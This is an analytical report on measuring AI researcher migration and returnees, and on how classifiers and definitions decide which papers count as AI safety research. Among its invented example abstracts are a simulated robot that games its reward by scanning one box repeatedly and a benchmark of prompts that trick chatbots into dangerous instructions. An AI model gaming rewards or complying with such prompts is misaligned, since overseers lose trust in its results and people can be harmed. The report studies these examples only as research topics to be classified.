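The dates of researchers' moves can also be used to measure what a country loses when they leave. US patent holders made about 70% of all patent citations to the papers these graduates wrote before leaving the US, and about 50% of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The destination country's share rose from about 2% to 10%. American companies and universities therefore remained the main users of the research after the move.

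### Two papers in a row

Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, used a much simpler rule. They took the OpenAlex profiles of 157,470 people who had ever listed an Indian institution and had published between 10 and 200 papers. If a paper listed several affiliations for the author, they used the first. They recorded a move when the same new institution appeared on two consecutive papers, and a migration if that institution was in another country.

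The rule needs no training data, and anyone who downloads OpenAlex can apply it. But its strictness depends on how often a person publishes. Someone who writes 20 papers a year may publish two in three weeks, so a summer visit could count as a migration. For someone who publishes every other year, the rule requires evidence spread over two years. Counting years rather than papers, as Shvadron's team did, treats the two people more alike.

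The rule also relies on OpenAlex to identify which papers belong to the same person. Suppose a profile combines two people with the same name, one at an institution in India and one in Britain, who have published five papers each. If the ten papers appeared in random order, the profile would have at least two consecutive papers from each country 96% of the time, and the rule would record a migration that never happened. Siraj and colleagues illustrate the rule with two real careers, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

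Of the 97,308 researchers who began publishing in India, 27.8% later moved abroad. This rate can't be compared directly with the American 25%, because it covers a whole career and leaves out people who went abroad before their first paper. Many of India's AI researchers leave before then, for graduate school. Siraj and colleagues found no return for 73% of those who moved, but they treat this as an upper limit on permanent emigration, because some will return after the data end.

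Wu and colleagues used a much stricter rule, counting only researchers with a single move and at least five career years on either side of it. This removes most false moves, but also everyone who returned home and anyone who moved recently, so it would not be useful for estimating a national rate.

### What publication records miss

The most obvious gap is people who stop publishing. Shvadron's team linked 78% of graduates to at least one paper, but its migration rule requires five. Only 528,434 people met that requirement, at most two-thirds of the 800,000 in the core sample. The true 15-year rate would be about 21% if the other third left at half the measured rate, and about 33% if they left at twice that rate. The sampling error is tiny compared with that range, and the ORCID test doesn't measure this gap because it also covers only people who publish.

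The direction of this bias is unclear for AI. Many graduates join American companies that publish little, and since these people stayed, leaving them out makes emigration look more common than it is. Others go home to teach, or to work for companies and governments that publish nothing, and leaving them out makes emigration look less common. Raising the requirement to ten papers increases the measured rate, but this doesn't settle the question, because the team thinks the increase is partly due to people with more links being more likely to have a wrong one.

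A researcher who joins a closed laboratory after moving is a harder case, because the publication record still places them in the country they left. If Lin had stopped publishing when she reached London, she would count as having stayed in the US.

Publication records also show moves late. In one of the two careers that Siraj and colleagues reconstructed, a researcher began a postdoctoral post in Seoul in 2014, but the publication record dates the move to November 2015. This delay, the time the database takes to fill up, and a rule that requires two years with a foreign affiliation together mean that most people who left the US in 2025 won't appear as emigrants until about 2028. A move abroad and back within that time may never appear. Publication records are therefore a poor way to judge a recent change in visa policy.

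### Surveys and visas

The US government runs two surveys that avoid some of these problems. The Survey of Earned Doctorates collects the citizenship and plans of nearly 50,000 people a year, almost everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. It covers people who will never publish, and its results appear long before any papers could. But it records only intentions, which can change if a graduate is refused a visa or gets a good offer to stay. It also covers only immediate plans, which have little bearing on departures years later. If 10% leave within five years and 25% within 15, three in five of those departures happen after the fifth year.

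Roughly every two years, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients asks about 10% of past graduates where they live and work. About 65% respond. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* reports that the survey samples graduates living abroad less heavily, and that those it contacts are less likely to answer. Suppose 25 of every 100 graduates live abroad, and 50% of them respond, compared with 70% of those in the US. The overall response rate is then 65%, as in the real survey, but only 19% of the answers come from abroad, so the measured stay rate is 81% instead of 75%. Weighting can correct this if the survey's managers know who lives abroad, but they are most likely to have lost touch with those graduates. The agency that runs the survey has advised against using some editions to study international mobility.

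Visa records show whom a government allowed in and when, which makes them the quickest sign of a change in arrivals, such as the recent fall in US student visas. But some visa holders never come, and a student who later gets a work visa can appear twice without having moved again. The records contain little about departures and nothing about citizens who leave. They also sort people by type of visa, so it is hard to tell AI researchers from other computer scientists.

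### LinkedIn profiles

A LinkedIn profile can show a move within weeks. Stanford HAI's 2026 report uses the profiles of LinkedIn's more than 1.3 billion members and counts members as migrants if they change their profile location from one country to another, such as from Paris to London. Members count as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job, so the group includes many engineers and data scientists who do no research. The report gives each country's net flow of AI talent per 10,000 LinkedIn members in that country.

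The figures are hard to interpret because they are relative to all members rather than to AI workers. According to Stanford HAI, the US had a net gain of 1.2 AI workers per 10,000 members in 2025. About 0.88% of American members, or 88 in every 10,000, have AI engineering skills, so the net gain was about 1.4% of the AI workforce. But the report's next chart puts the American figure for 2025 at 0.92, which would make the gain about 1%. For Canada, the two charts give 1.23 and 0.07. A difference between two countries is too small to rank them by if it is smaller than these discrepancies.

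The same report's Zeki series, which tracks authors and inventors, implies a net American gain in 2025 of 0.14% of the stock, as worked out in the opening section. That is between a seventh and a tenth of the gain on LinkedIn. Australia had one of the larger net gains on LinkedIn in 2025, about 1.8 per 10,000 members, but a small net loss in the Zeki series, as Stanford HAI presents it. Both could be right, since a country can attract engineers while it loses researchers.

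Net flows are also easy to misreport. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* states in a headline that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the US than in 2017, but the chart beside it shows net flows, not arrivals. If arrivals had stayed at 1,000 while departures rose from 764 to 974, the net flow would also have fallen by 89%. The headline figure therefore can't show whether the US needs policies to attract newcomers or to keep the people already there.

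The two main LinkedIn sources are of little use for China. Stanford's 2026 sample covers 48 economies, including Hong Kong but not mainland China. The OECD's *LinkedIn data*, an undated method note for its AI website, limits inclusion to countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force. It makes an exception for India, but mainland China almost certainly falls below that threshold.

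This gap also distorts the figures for countries that are in the sample. The American net flow probably counts a move to or from China only if the person changes their location on LinkedIn. A student from Shanghai who opens an account after arriving in Pittsburgh has no earlier location to change, so her arrival isn't counted. If she later takes a job in Beijing, where few colleagues or employers use the site, she may never update her profile, and LinkedIn will keep counting her in the American workforce.

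## Measuring how many researchers return home

A researcher from China who earns a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then takes a job in Shanghai is a returnee. Three recent studies estimate the share of researchers who return home at 10%, 28% and about 70%. All three figures can be right, because each is a share of a different group of people.

| Study | Denominator | Numerator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
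| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions | Those at Chinese institutions in 2025 | 10% |
| The Economist | NeurIPS 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees and foreign graduate degrees | Those working in China | 28% |
| Hoover Institution | Authors of DeepSeek's papers who have worked or studied outside China | Those who ended up in China | 70.3% |

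### Following a group from its starting point

By 2025, 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to institutions in other countries. The 95% intervals are 79% to 92% for the share who stayed and 5.5% to 17.4% for the share who went to China.

They compare the 87% with a historical stay rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the US for doctorates. But *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) reports that the five-year stay rate for Chinese science and engineering doctorates fell from more than 90% for graduates of the early 2000s to about 83% for recent graduates. The interval around the 87% includes both 90% and 83%, so the cohort is too small to show whether AI researchers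 followed this decline. A study would need about 170 people to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the two rates.

The study's manual searches also found researchers who no longer publish. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for US companies, 40 are professors and 6 are still doctoral students or postdocs. The study leaves out anyone who went home before 2019 and anyone who reached the US afterward.

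If the follow-up used the same headquarters rule as the original sample, it also tracks where a researcher's employer is based rather than where the researcher lives. A researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as staying, and one who joined ByteDance's office in San Jose would count as leaving.

### Taking a snapshot

The Economist found that 28% of NeurIPS 2025 authors with a Chinese first degree and a foreign graduate degree worked in China, up from 12% in 2019. The 2019 figure covers roughly 127 people, about 15 of them back in China, which gives an interval of 7% to 19%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

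The return rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort would produce about half of this rise. Of every 100 such authors in 2019, 12 were already in China. If 10% of the other 88 returned over the next six years, the share in China would reach 21%. A snapshot includes returns from all earlier years, while a cohort includes only those after it starts.

Most of the remaining rise probably comes from new people. About 810 authors from China worked in the US in 2019, so a 10% return rate means about 80 returnees, and about 110 others had already returned. By a similarly rough calculation, about 1,500 authors at the 2025 conference were returnees. So at least 85% of them were not authors at the 2019 conference, and a follow-up of the 2019 authors could not have found them.

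The snapshot also omits people who stop publishing. If researchers who stay abroad join closed laboratories while returnees keep publishing, the share in China rises without anyone moving. For this to raise the share from 21% to 28%, about a third of those abroad would have to stop publishing at the conference while every returnee continued, so it could explain only part of the gap.

The return rate more than doubled, but returnees account for little of the rise in China's retention:

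| Of 100 authors with Chinese first degrees | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Went abroad for graduate school | 65 | 40 |
| Went abroad and now work in China | 8 | 11 |
| Went to graduate school in China and now work there | 29 | 57 |
| All who work in China | 37 | 68 |

Returnees supplied 3 of the 31 extra people at home. The other 28 had never left for graduate school. These numbers are approximate, because the 65 comes from the 2018 conference and the table assumes that everyone went to graduate school. Even so, a policy aimed only at winning people back would affect a small part of the change.

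### Starting from the destination

The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of these (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had a US affiliation at some point, and most of those are now in China.

DeepSeek's papers don't show that most Chinese researchers who train in the US go home. People who stay in the US seldom write papers for DeepSeek, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who would lower the return rate. Suppose 1,000 researchers from China finish US doctorates and 100 go home. A company in Hangzhou lists 18 of the returnees on its papers, along with 2 outside collaborators from the 900 who stayed. Of these 20 people, 90% live in China, although only 10% of the graduates returned. If 200 went home instead and the company recruited at the same rates, the share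 living in China would rise only to 95%.

For the same reason, the sample gives little support to Hoover's conclusion that American institutions have trouble retaining the researchers they train. The sample also cannot show whether a longer stay in the US makes return less likely, although Hoover reports no such effect. Only 13 authors had spent five or more years there, and anyone whose long stay led them to settle in America would probably not be on the list.

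The DeepSeek data are much better evidence of where a leading Chinese laboratory finds its staff. The home-grown share would be 65% if none of the 85 authors without known affiliations had ever left China, and 41% if all of them had. The higher end is more likely, since people without a recorded affiliation tend to be junior. The author lists also include people who aren't researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the first version of the study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff among the V3 paper's 197 authors.

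Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further than these data allow. It describes DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China, and concludes that people who never left the country are building China's most advanced AI. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, but that group was only 18 people. Among all the authors with known affiliations, 126 had at least one affiliation outside China. Some of those were probably short visits, so fewer would have foreign degrees. The founder of Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon.

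### Returns that may never have happened

Some of the foreign affiliations in the DeepSeek data look like mistakes. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, including those from profiles that combine different people's records. Their list of US institutions includes Creative Commons, several hospitals, the optics society Optica, and the researcher registry ORCID. Two of the 31 people who worked on all five early DeepSeek papers, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, appear in the study as researchers who moved to the US and stayed. They may have worked for DeepSeek from the US, but the simpler explanation is that some of the papers in their profiles belong to other people.

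Such errors would also create false returnees. If one paper by a namesake in Ohio enters the profile of someone who has always worked in Beijing, the record shows China, US, China. Of the 49 authors with US affiliations in the first version, 31 had spent only one year there, and a single misattributed paper would produce the same pattern. Some of these visits were surely real, but each false one moves a person from the home-grown group to the returnees, so the 53.5% is probably too low and the 80 too high. Reading the CVs of everyone with a one-year stay would settle most cases in a day or two.

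### Recent graduates have had less time to return

Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 and still works in Boston may go home in 2031. A study that ends in 2025 can record only that this person hasn't returned yet. Statisticians call this right-censoring, meaning that observation stops before the event has had time to happen. Counting everyone who hasn't returned as settled abroad underestimates the return rate, and the error grows with the share of recent graduates in the sample.

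The *China AI Atlas* puts the delay before Chinese AI researchers return home at seven to ten years. Siraj and colleagues found that Indian researchers who went abroad left for the first time a median of 7 years after their first paper. Those who returned did so a median of 12 to 14 years after that paper, depending on where they had been. The gap of five to seven years between these medians probably understates the delay, because people who will return late aren't yet in the data.

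The error can be large. Suppose that in every graduating class, 10% go home within two years, 20% within five and 30% within ten. At the end of 2025, an analyst has 100 people who graduated in 2015, 300 from 2020 and 900 from 2023. So far 30, 60 and 90 of them have returned, which is 180 of 1,300, or 14%. That is less than half of the 30% who will return within ten years.

The remedy is to count by years since the degree and, for each period, to include only people whom the data follow to the end of it:

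| Years since degree | Abroad at the start of the period | Returned during it | Share | Total returned so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1,300 | 130 | 10% | 10% |
| 3–5 | 360 | 40 | 11.1% | 20% |
| 6–10 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 30% |

The 2023 graduates drop out after the first row and the 2020 graduates after the second. The last column comes from multiplying the shares who stayed:

$$\text{returned} = 1-(1-0.10)(1-0.111)(1-0.125) = 0.30$$

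This method, a simple form of the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the class of 2023 will behave in its sixth to tenth years as the class of 2015 did. That is doubtful for China, where AI jobs are far better than they were a decade ago. It's therefore worth also publishing a separate return rate for each class, measured the same number of years after the degree. If 10% of the 2015 class and 20% of the 2023 class had returned within two years, return would be speeding up, whatever the combined figure.

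The same table can include Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort if each person is counted only from when they joined the study. Someone with a 2009 doctorate joined ten years after the degree and should be counted only from year ten, because classmates who had already gone home weren't in the sample. The cohort's 10% return rate covers only six years. That is about 1.7% a year, and at that pace 30% would have returned after 20 years. A doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back to China. One student's circle is weak evidence, but a 30% lifetime rate would be compatible with 10% in six years.

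### Repeated moves and two jobs at once

Some researchers go home and leave again. Zegart and Johnston sorted most of the 49 DeepSeek authors with US affiliations by the path their records showed. The return rate among them depends on which paths qualify:

| Definition of a returnee | Returnees | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Began in China, latest affiliation in China | 21 | 43% |
| Latest affiliation in China, wherever they began | 32 | 65% |
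| Latest affiliation in China, or went back once and left again | 36 | 73% |

The first and second rows differ by 11 people whose first recorded papers came from the US. Each could be a returning Chinese student or an American, and the place of a first paper can't show which. The Stanford Center's study has a similar problem. It infers ethnicity from names and counts ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees when their affiliation changes from overseas to China, so an ethnically Chinese Singaporean who takes a first job in Shanghai counts as returning.

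For most purposes, the main figure should be the number of people working in the home country at the end of the study, with the number who ever returned reported separately. The second number is the right one for judging a recruitment program, because a program that brings home 100 people and loses 60 within three years has a different problem from one that brings home 40 and keeps them all.

A professor may run a laboratory in Michigan and hold a part-time chair in Beijing. Under the rule for authors with two countries, this person counts as half a researcher in each. If 5 of the 87 who stayed in the US also had Chinese posts, the number of returnees would rise from 10 to 12.5 if each gets half credit, or to 15 with full credit. An honorary title and a half-time job look the same in an author's address on a paper, but CVs sometimes give the dates and duties.

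### Who comes back

A headcount gives each returnee the same weight. Of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang counted, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its Kimi models. Losing Yang mattered more to the US than losing an average member of the cohort.

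It is less clear that returnees were better than those who stayed. Half of the ten returnees became professors, as did 46% of the 87 who stayed. Two of the returnees became founders, compared with three of those who stayed, but if the five founders were distributed at random, at least two would be returnees about 8% of the time.

Weighting people by influence replaces the headcount with a share of total weight:

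$$\text{weighted return share}=\frac{\text{total weight of returnees}}{\text{total weight of everyone in the cohort}}$$

If each returnee counted three times as much as anyone else, the 10% share would become 25%, or 30 out of 120. If Yang had a weight of 20 and everyone else had 1, the share would be 24%. Leaving Yang out would lower it to 9%. A weighted figure from a small cohort can depend almost entirely on one person, so reports should give it alongside the headcount and also show it without the most influential returnee.

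If the question is whether a country is losing its best people, the weights should be based on researchers' records before they moved. Yang's later success, for example, was partly due to the money and staff available in China. Hoover's citation counts include citations from both before and after the move. The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers. Hoover also found that the 80 authors with US affiliations were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Merged profiles would produce the same pattern, because a profile that combines two people has more papers, citations and countries.

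The Stanford Center's study handles this better because it scores scientists against others who published in the same year and adjusts for co-authors. Among Chinese scientists in the US, the top half's likelihood of returning, relative to the bottom half's, rose by about 3 percentage points between 2003 and 2022. Almost all of this change came from chemistry. Returning chemists later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the US, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs. The data cover elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so they give no direct evidence about AI, and the differences between fields are a reason not to assume that a result from one holds in another.

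Returnees can also improve the work of people who never left. In the same study, local scientists' citation scores rose by about 8% in the year they first wrote a paper with a returnee, and by about 15% three years later. All of them already had co-authors abroad, so the gain probably reflects more than foreign contacts. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute points to tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. A headcount of returnees doesn't capture these effects. But universities that attract returnees may be improving for other reasons. That objection applies more strongly to the study's other finding, a 17% gain among scientists who never worked with a returnee.

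### Reporting a returnee figure

A returnee figure should state how people got into the sample, where they were at the start and the end, and how many fall into each outcome, including those whom nobody could trace. It also needs an interval, a breakdown by years since the degree, and a rule for people with two posts. For Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort, a full statement would look like this, with blanks where they didn't publish the number:

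A sample of 100 researchers from NeurIPS 2019 had first degrees from China and worked for US institutions at the time. In 2025, 10 of them worked for Chinese institutions (95% interval 5.5% to 17.4%), 87 for US ones and 3 for institutions elsewhere. Of the 10, __ lived in China. Another __ held posts in both countries, and __ had gone home and left again. The share who returned was __ among those who, in 2019, were within five years of their last degree and __ among the rest. Two of the 10 founded companies, two lead teams at large firms and five are professors.

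An annual count of returnees can rise because researchers abroad become more likely to return or because there are more of them. The Stanford Center counted 31 returnees to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, a 45-fold rise. Dividing each count by the number of Chinese scientists abroad that year would show how much of the rise came from each cause.

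## Deciding which papers count as safety research

To count AI safety researchers, an analyst first has to identify the safety papers, and researchers disagree about which papers qualify. A study of bias in loan decisions, for example, is safety research under one common definition but not another. The choice of definition can change which of two countries seems to do more safety research.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

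ETO defines safety research broadly, as work on getting deployed AI systems to do their jobs with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness (whether a system still works on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, and monitoring. ETO leaves out general improvements in accuracy, most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and studies of AI research itself. Safety also has to be a paper's main subject, so a short impact statement at the end isn't enough.

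*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of control, catastrophe or misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). It puts fairness and privacy in a separate ethics class, and the robustness of smaller models in a reliability class. Silva and Oduro took this definition from leading AI companies' safety frameworks in order to criticise it for leaving harm to Black people outside what the field calls safety.

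Some counts are even narrower. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts only papers about frontier models, mainly the largest general-purpose models.

These five invented abstracts show where the definitions part:

- Loan audit: "We test a bank's loan-scoring model on 40,000 past applications. It rejects women 1.4 times as often as men with the same income and debts."
- Road signs: "A few stickers make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit. Our training method cuts such errors from 61% to 12%."
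- Warehouse robot: "We reward a simulated robot for each box it scans, and it learns to scan one box over and over. Our method detects such flawed rewards before more capable systems exploit them."
- Jailbreak benchmark: "We collect 800 prompts that trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions, and measure how often 14 large models comply."
- Sparse autoencoder: "We train a small network to split a large language model's internal activity into separate features, and find some that respond to false statements."

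| Abstract | Broad | Narrow | Frontier models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan audit | Yes (bias) | No (ethics) | No |
| Road signs | Yes (robustness) | No (reliability) | No |
| Warehouse robot | Yes (reward specification) | Yes (misalignment) | No |
| Jailbreak benchmark | Yes (hostile inputs) | Yes (red-teaming) | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes (explainability) | Yes (interpretability) | Yes |

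The warehouse paper counts as narrow safety research mostly because the last sentence of its abstract mentions more capable systems. Silva and Oduro's method scores how central the safety concern is to each abstract, and without that sentence the paper would probably count as ordinary machine learning. Two laboratories doing identical work could therefore get different labels if only one of them habitually mentions future risks. The road-sign paper would move closer to narrow safety research if it were about a chatbot.

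Suppose country A publishes 300 papers like the loan audit and the road-sign defence and 100 like the other three, while country B publishes 100 of the first kind and 200 of the second. A leads 400 to 300 under the broad definition, and B leads 200 to 100 under the narrow one.

### What ETO's error rates show

The Emerging Technology Observatory built its classifier from 2,806 articles it had picked as possible safety research. Staff read the title and abstract of each and marked it as safety or not. The team then wrote 83 rough labelling rules, of which 69 matched words, venues or publication years and 14 used groups of similar articles. Software combined the rules' sometimes conflicting results into a provisional label for every article, including 15,000 that nobody had labelled by hand. The team trained the classifier on those provisional labels. The precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8%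 given in the opening section were measured on articles held back from training.

Other researchers at Georgetown labelled 256 of the articles independently and agreed with ETO's staff on 75%. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because two people who both reject most articles will often agree by chance.

The share of safety papers in the test set matters here, and it can be calculated from ETO's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. The classifier's F1 was 76.3% on safety papers, and the average of its F1 scores on safety papers and other papers was 82.5%, so its F1 on other papers must have been 88.7%. These scores are possible only if about 31% of the test papers were about safety.

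If both readers marked 31% of the 256 articles as safety research, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) would be about 0.42. A second reader scored against the first would have a precision of about 60%, lower than the classifier's. Much of the classifier's measured error may therefore come from the vague definition of safety research, which better software wouldn't fix.

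The 31% also shows that the test articles were very different from AI research as a whole. ETO's current figures imply that the classifier flagged about 56,000 of roughly two million AI articles as safety research, or 2.8%. In the test, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the articles that weren't about safety. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged a quarter of a million AI articles, more than four times the 56,000 it flagged in total. Its false-positive rate across all AI research must therefore be much lower, but nobody outside ETO knows how much lower. A rate of 0.8% would give a precision of about 72%, close to the published figure, while a rate of 2% would give 30%.

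An analyst could easily tell a precision of 72% from one of 30% by reading 100 flagged articles drawn at random.

The recall figure is probably too high as well. CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, applies the safety classifier only to papers that its other classifiers have marked as AI. If those classifiers catch 90% of safety papers, overall recall is 72%. The papers they miss are probably the ones with the least technical vocabulary, such as studies of how hospital staff use an AI tool.

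ETO's counts may also misstate trends. Some of the 83 rules used the publication year, and if they favoured recent articles, part of the growth in the counts comes from the rules. ETO introduced its safety label in 2023, and its change log lists no retraining since. The classifier may therefore miss papers with terms that became common later, such as "sparse autoencoder".

### Safety papers at the main conferences

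A 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) used a narrow definition of safety research. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Silva and Oduro used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including those three.

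| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%) | |

The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS hasn't yet taken place. The two series agree closely, but they aren't independent evidence. Both relied on versions of the same language model, DeepSeek, and both used only titles and abstracts, so they could share the same mistakes.

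Silva and Oduro also ran a sample through a second model, from Google's Gemma family. One author read the abstracts in the 131 cases where the two models disagreed, and agreed with the DeepSeek label in 96 of them. This check doesn't catch papers that both models mislabeled, since nobody reviewed the labels on which they agreed.

Since 2024 the conference shares have been higher than the 2.8% found by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), even though ETO's definition is broader. This is partly because ETO's figure is an average for 2019–2024, and the three conferences averaged only 1.9% over those years. The pools of papers also differ. ETO's two million AI articles include nearly 200,000 on medicine, many of which presumably just apply AI to a medical problem, while the conferences are where people who build AI methods publish. A broad count and a narrow count are comparable only when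 both use the same papers. ETO publishes its safety label for every AI paper in OpenAlex with an English title or abstract, so an analyst could look up the labels for the conference papers and see how many more the broad definition includes.

The subfields are also uneven:

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
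| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. The two classifications split papers differently between red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but in both, these categories together make up 25% of the safety papers. Subfield counts should therefore combine neighbouring categories that a classifier can't separate consistently.

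Conferences publish hardly any research on control (preventing harm from a system that may be working against its users), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them) or AI welfare. This may be partly because each paper is assigned only one subfield, so a control paper may appear under monitoring or oversight, but the larger reason is probably that researchers on these subjects publish elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that the newest safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts, and they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers to their collection. A country whose safety researchers specialise in control would appear to have almost none if the count included only conference papers.

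### Error rates that differ by country

ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019–2024 with at least one author in the US and 6,772 with at least one in China. Multiplying each count by precision and dividing by recall, as in the opening section, gives about 10,840 American and 6,200 Chinese safety articles. This correction multiplies both counts by 0.916, so the US-to-China ratio stays at 1.75.

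It changes if the classifier does better on one country's papers than the other's:

| Assumption | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates for both | 10,840 | 6,200 | 1.75 |
| Precision of 60% for China | 10,840 | 5,090 | 2.13 |
| Precision of 60% for the US | 8,890 | 6,200 | 1.43 |
| Recall of 65% for China | 10,840 | 7,620 | 1.42 |

The rules for identifying safety papers probably make different errors for China and the US. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, according to Concordia AI's report. A Chinese team writing in English may therefore use "safety" for a paper on protecting a model's data from theft. A keyword rule could flag that paper, which would lower the rule's precision for China. China's output also grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the US, so a larger share of its papers is recent. Rules that favour recent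 papers would inflate its total more than the US total.

Gaps in coverage bias the comparison in the other direction, by undercounting Chinese research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* cautions that its figures omit articles published only in Chinese, and ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals. Corrections based on English papers can't fix this. China would match the United States if about 4,600 of its safety articles were missing, which these data can't rule out. Classification errors alone are much less likely to close the gap. If recall were equal, precision would have to be something like 50% for American papers and 87% for Chinese ones.

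A classifier can get the total right and still be bad at comparing groups. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a language model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which matched the true share only because its errors cancelled. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With those error rates, it would label 51% of tweets as hateful in a group where 60% were, and 33% in a group where 20% were, so a threefold difference would shrink to about one and a half. Two countries with different shares of safety research could look too similar for the same reason.

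*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore corrects each group with its own error rates. Its three comparisons between two groups had gaps of 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If each group's rate could be off by five points, only the 17-point gap was certain to keep its direction.

If an analyst read 200 flagged papers from each country and found that 73% of each sample was safety research, the ratio of 1.75 would have a 95% interval of about 1.55 to 1.97, assuming equal recall.

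### Whether to count ethics research too

ETO's definition includes much of what other people call AI ethics, so analysts who use it count at least part of two research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. On test papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was neither. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

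They then linked authors who had written papers together, and 83.1% of these links connected two people in the same group. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random.

The communities write mostly among themselves, but the divide is less complete than the 83.1% suggests. More than half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers used terms from both lists. Pairs of ethics researchers were also less likely to be connected within five steps (15.0%) than pairs made up of an ethics researcher and a safety researcher (16.9%).

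AI safety and AI ethics papers seldom engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined its concerns with their own. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since most papers on any subject ignore neighbouring fields.

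The best argument for counting both safety and ethics papers is that the two fields share problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both work on explaining models, learning human values, and governance. Excluding ethics can also mean counting only some of the research on a single tool. Silva and Oduro describe studies in which toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. These findings are about safety measures but were framed and published as ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms. A ministry that wants to know who could find the faults in a public chatbot needs to count the people who wrote such studies.

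A combined count of ethics and safety papers mostly measures ethics research. Silva and Oduro's corpus has 4,226 ethics papers, 976 of them about privacy or surveillance, and 2,182 safety papers. Safety's share of all papers rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the combined share rose from 5% to 12%, so adding the two together would hide most of the growth in safety research. The skills also differ between the two fields. About 38% of the safety papers examined a model's internal workings, compared with 2% of the ethics papers, while 11% of the ethics papers and 1% of the safety papers studied people. A government looking for staff to test whether a model could help build a weapon would learn little from the combined figure.

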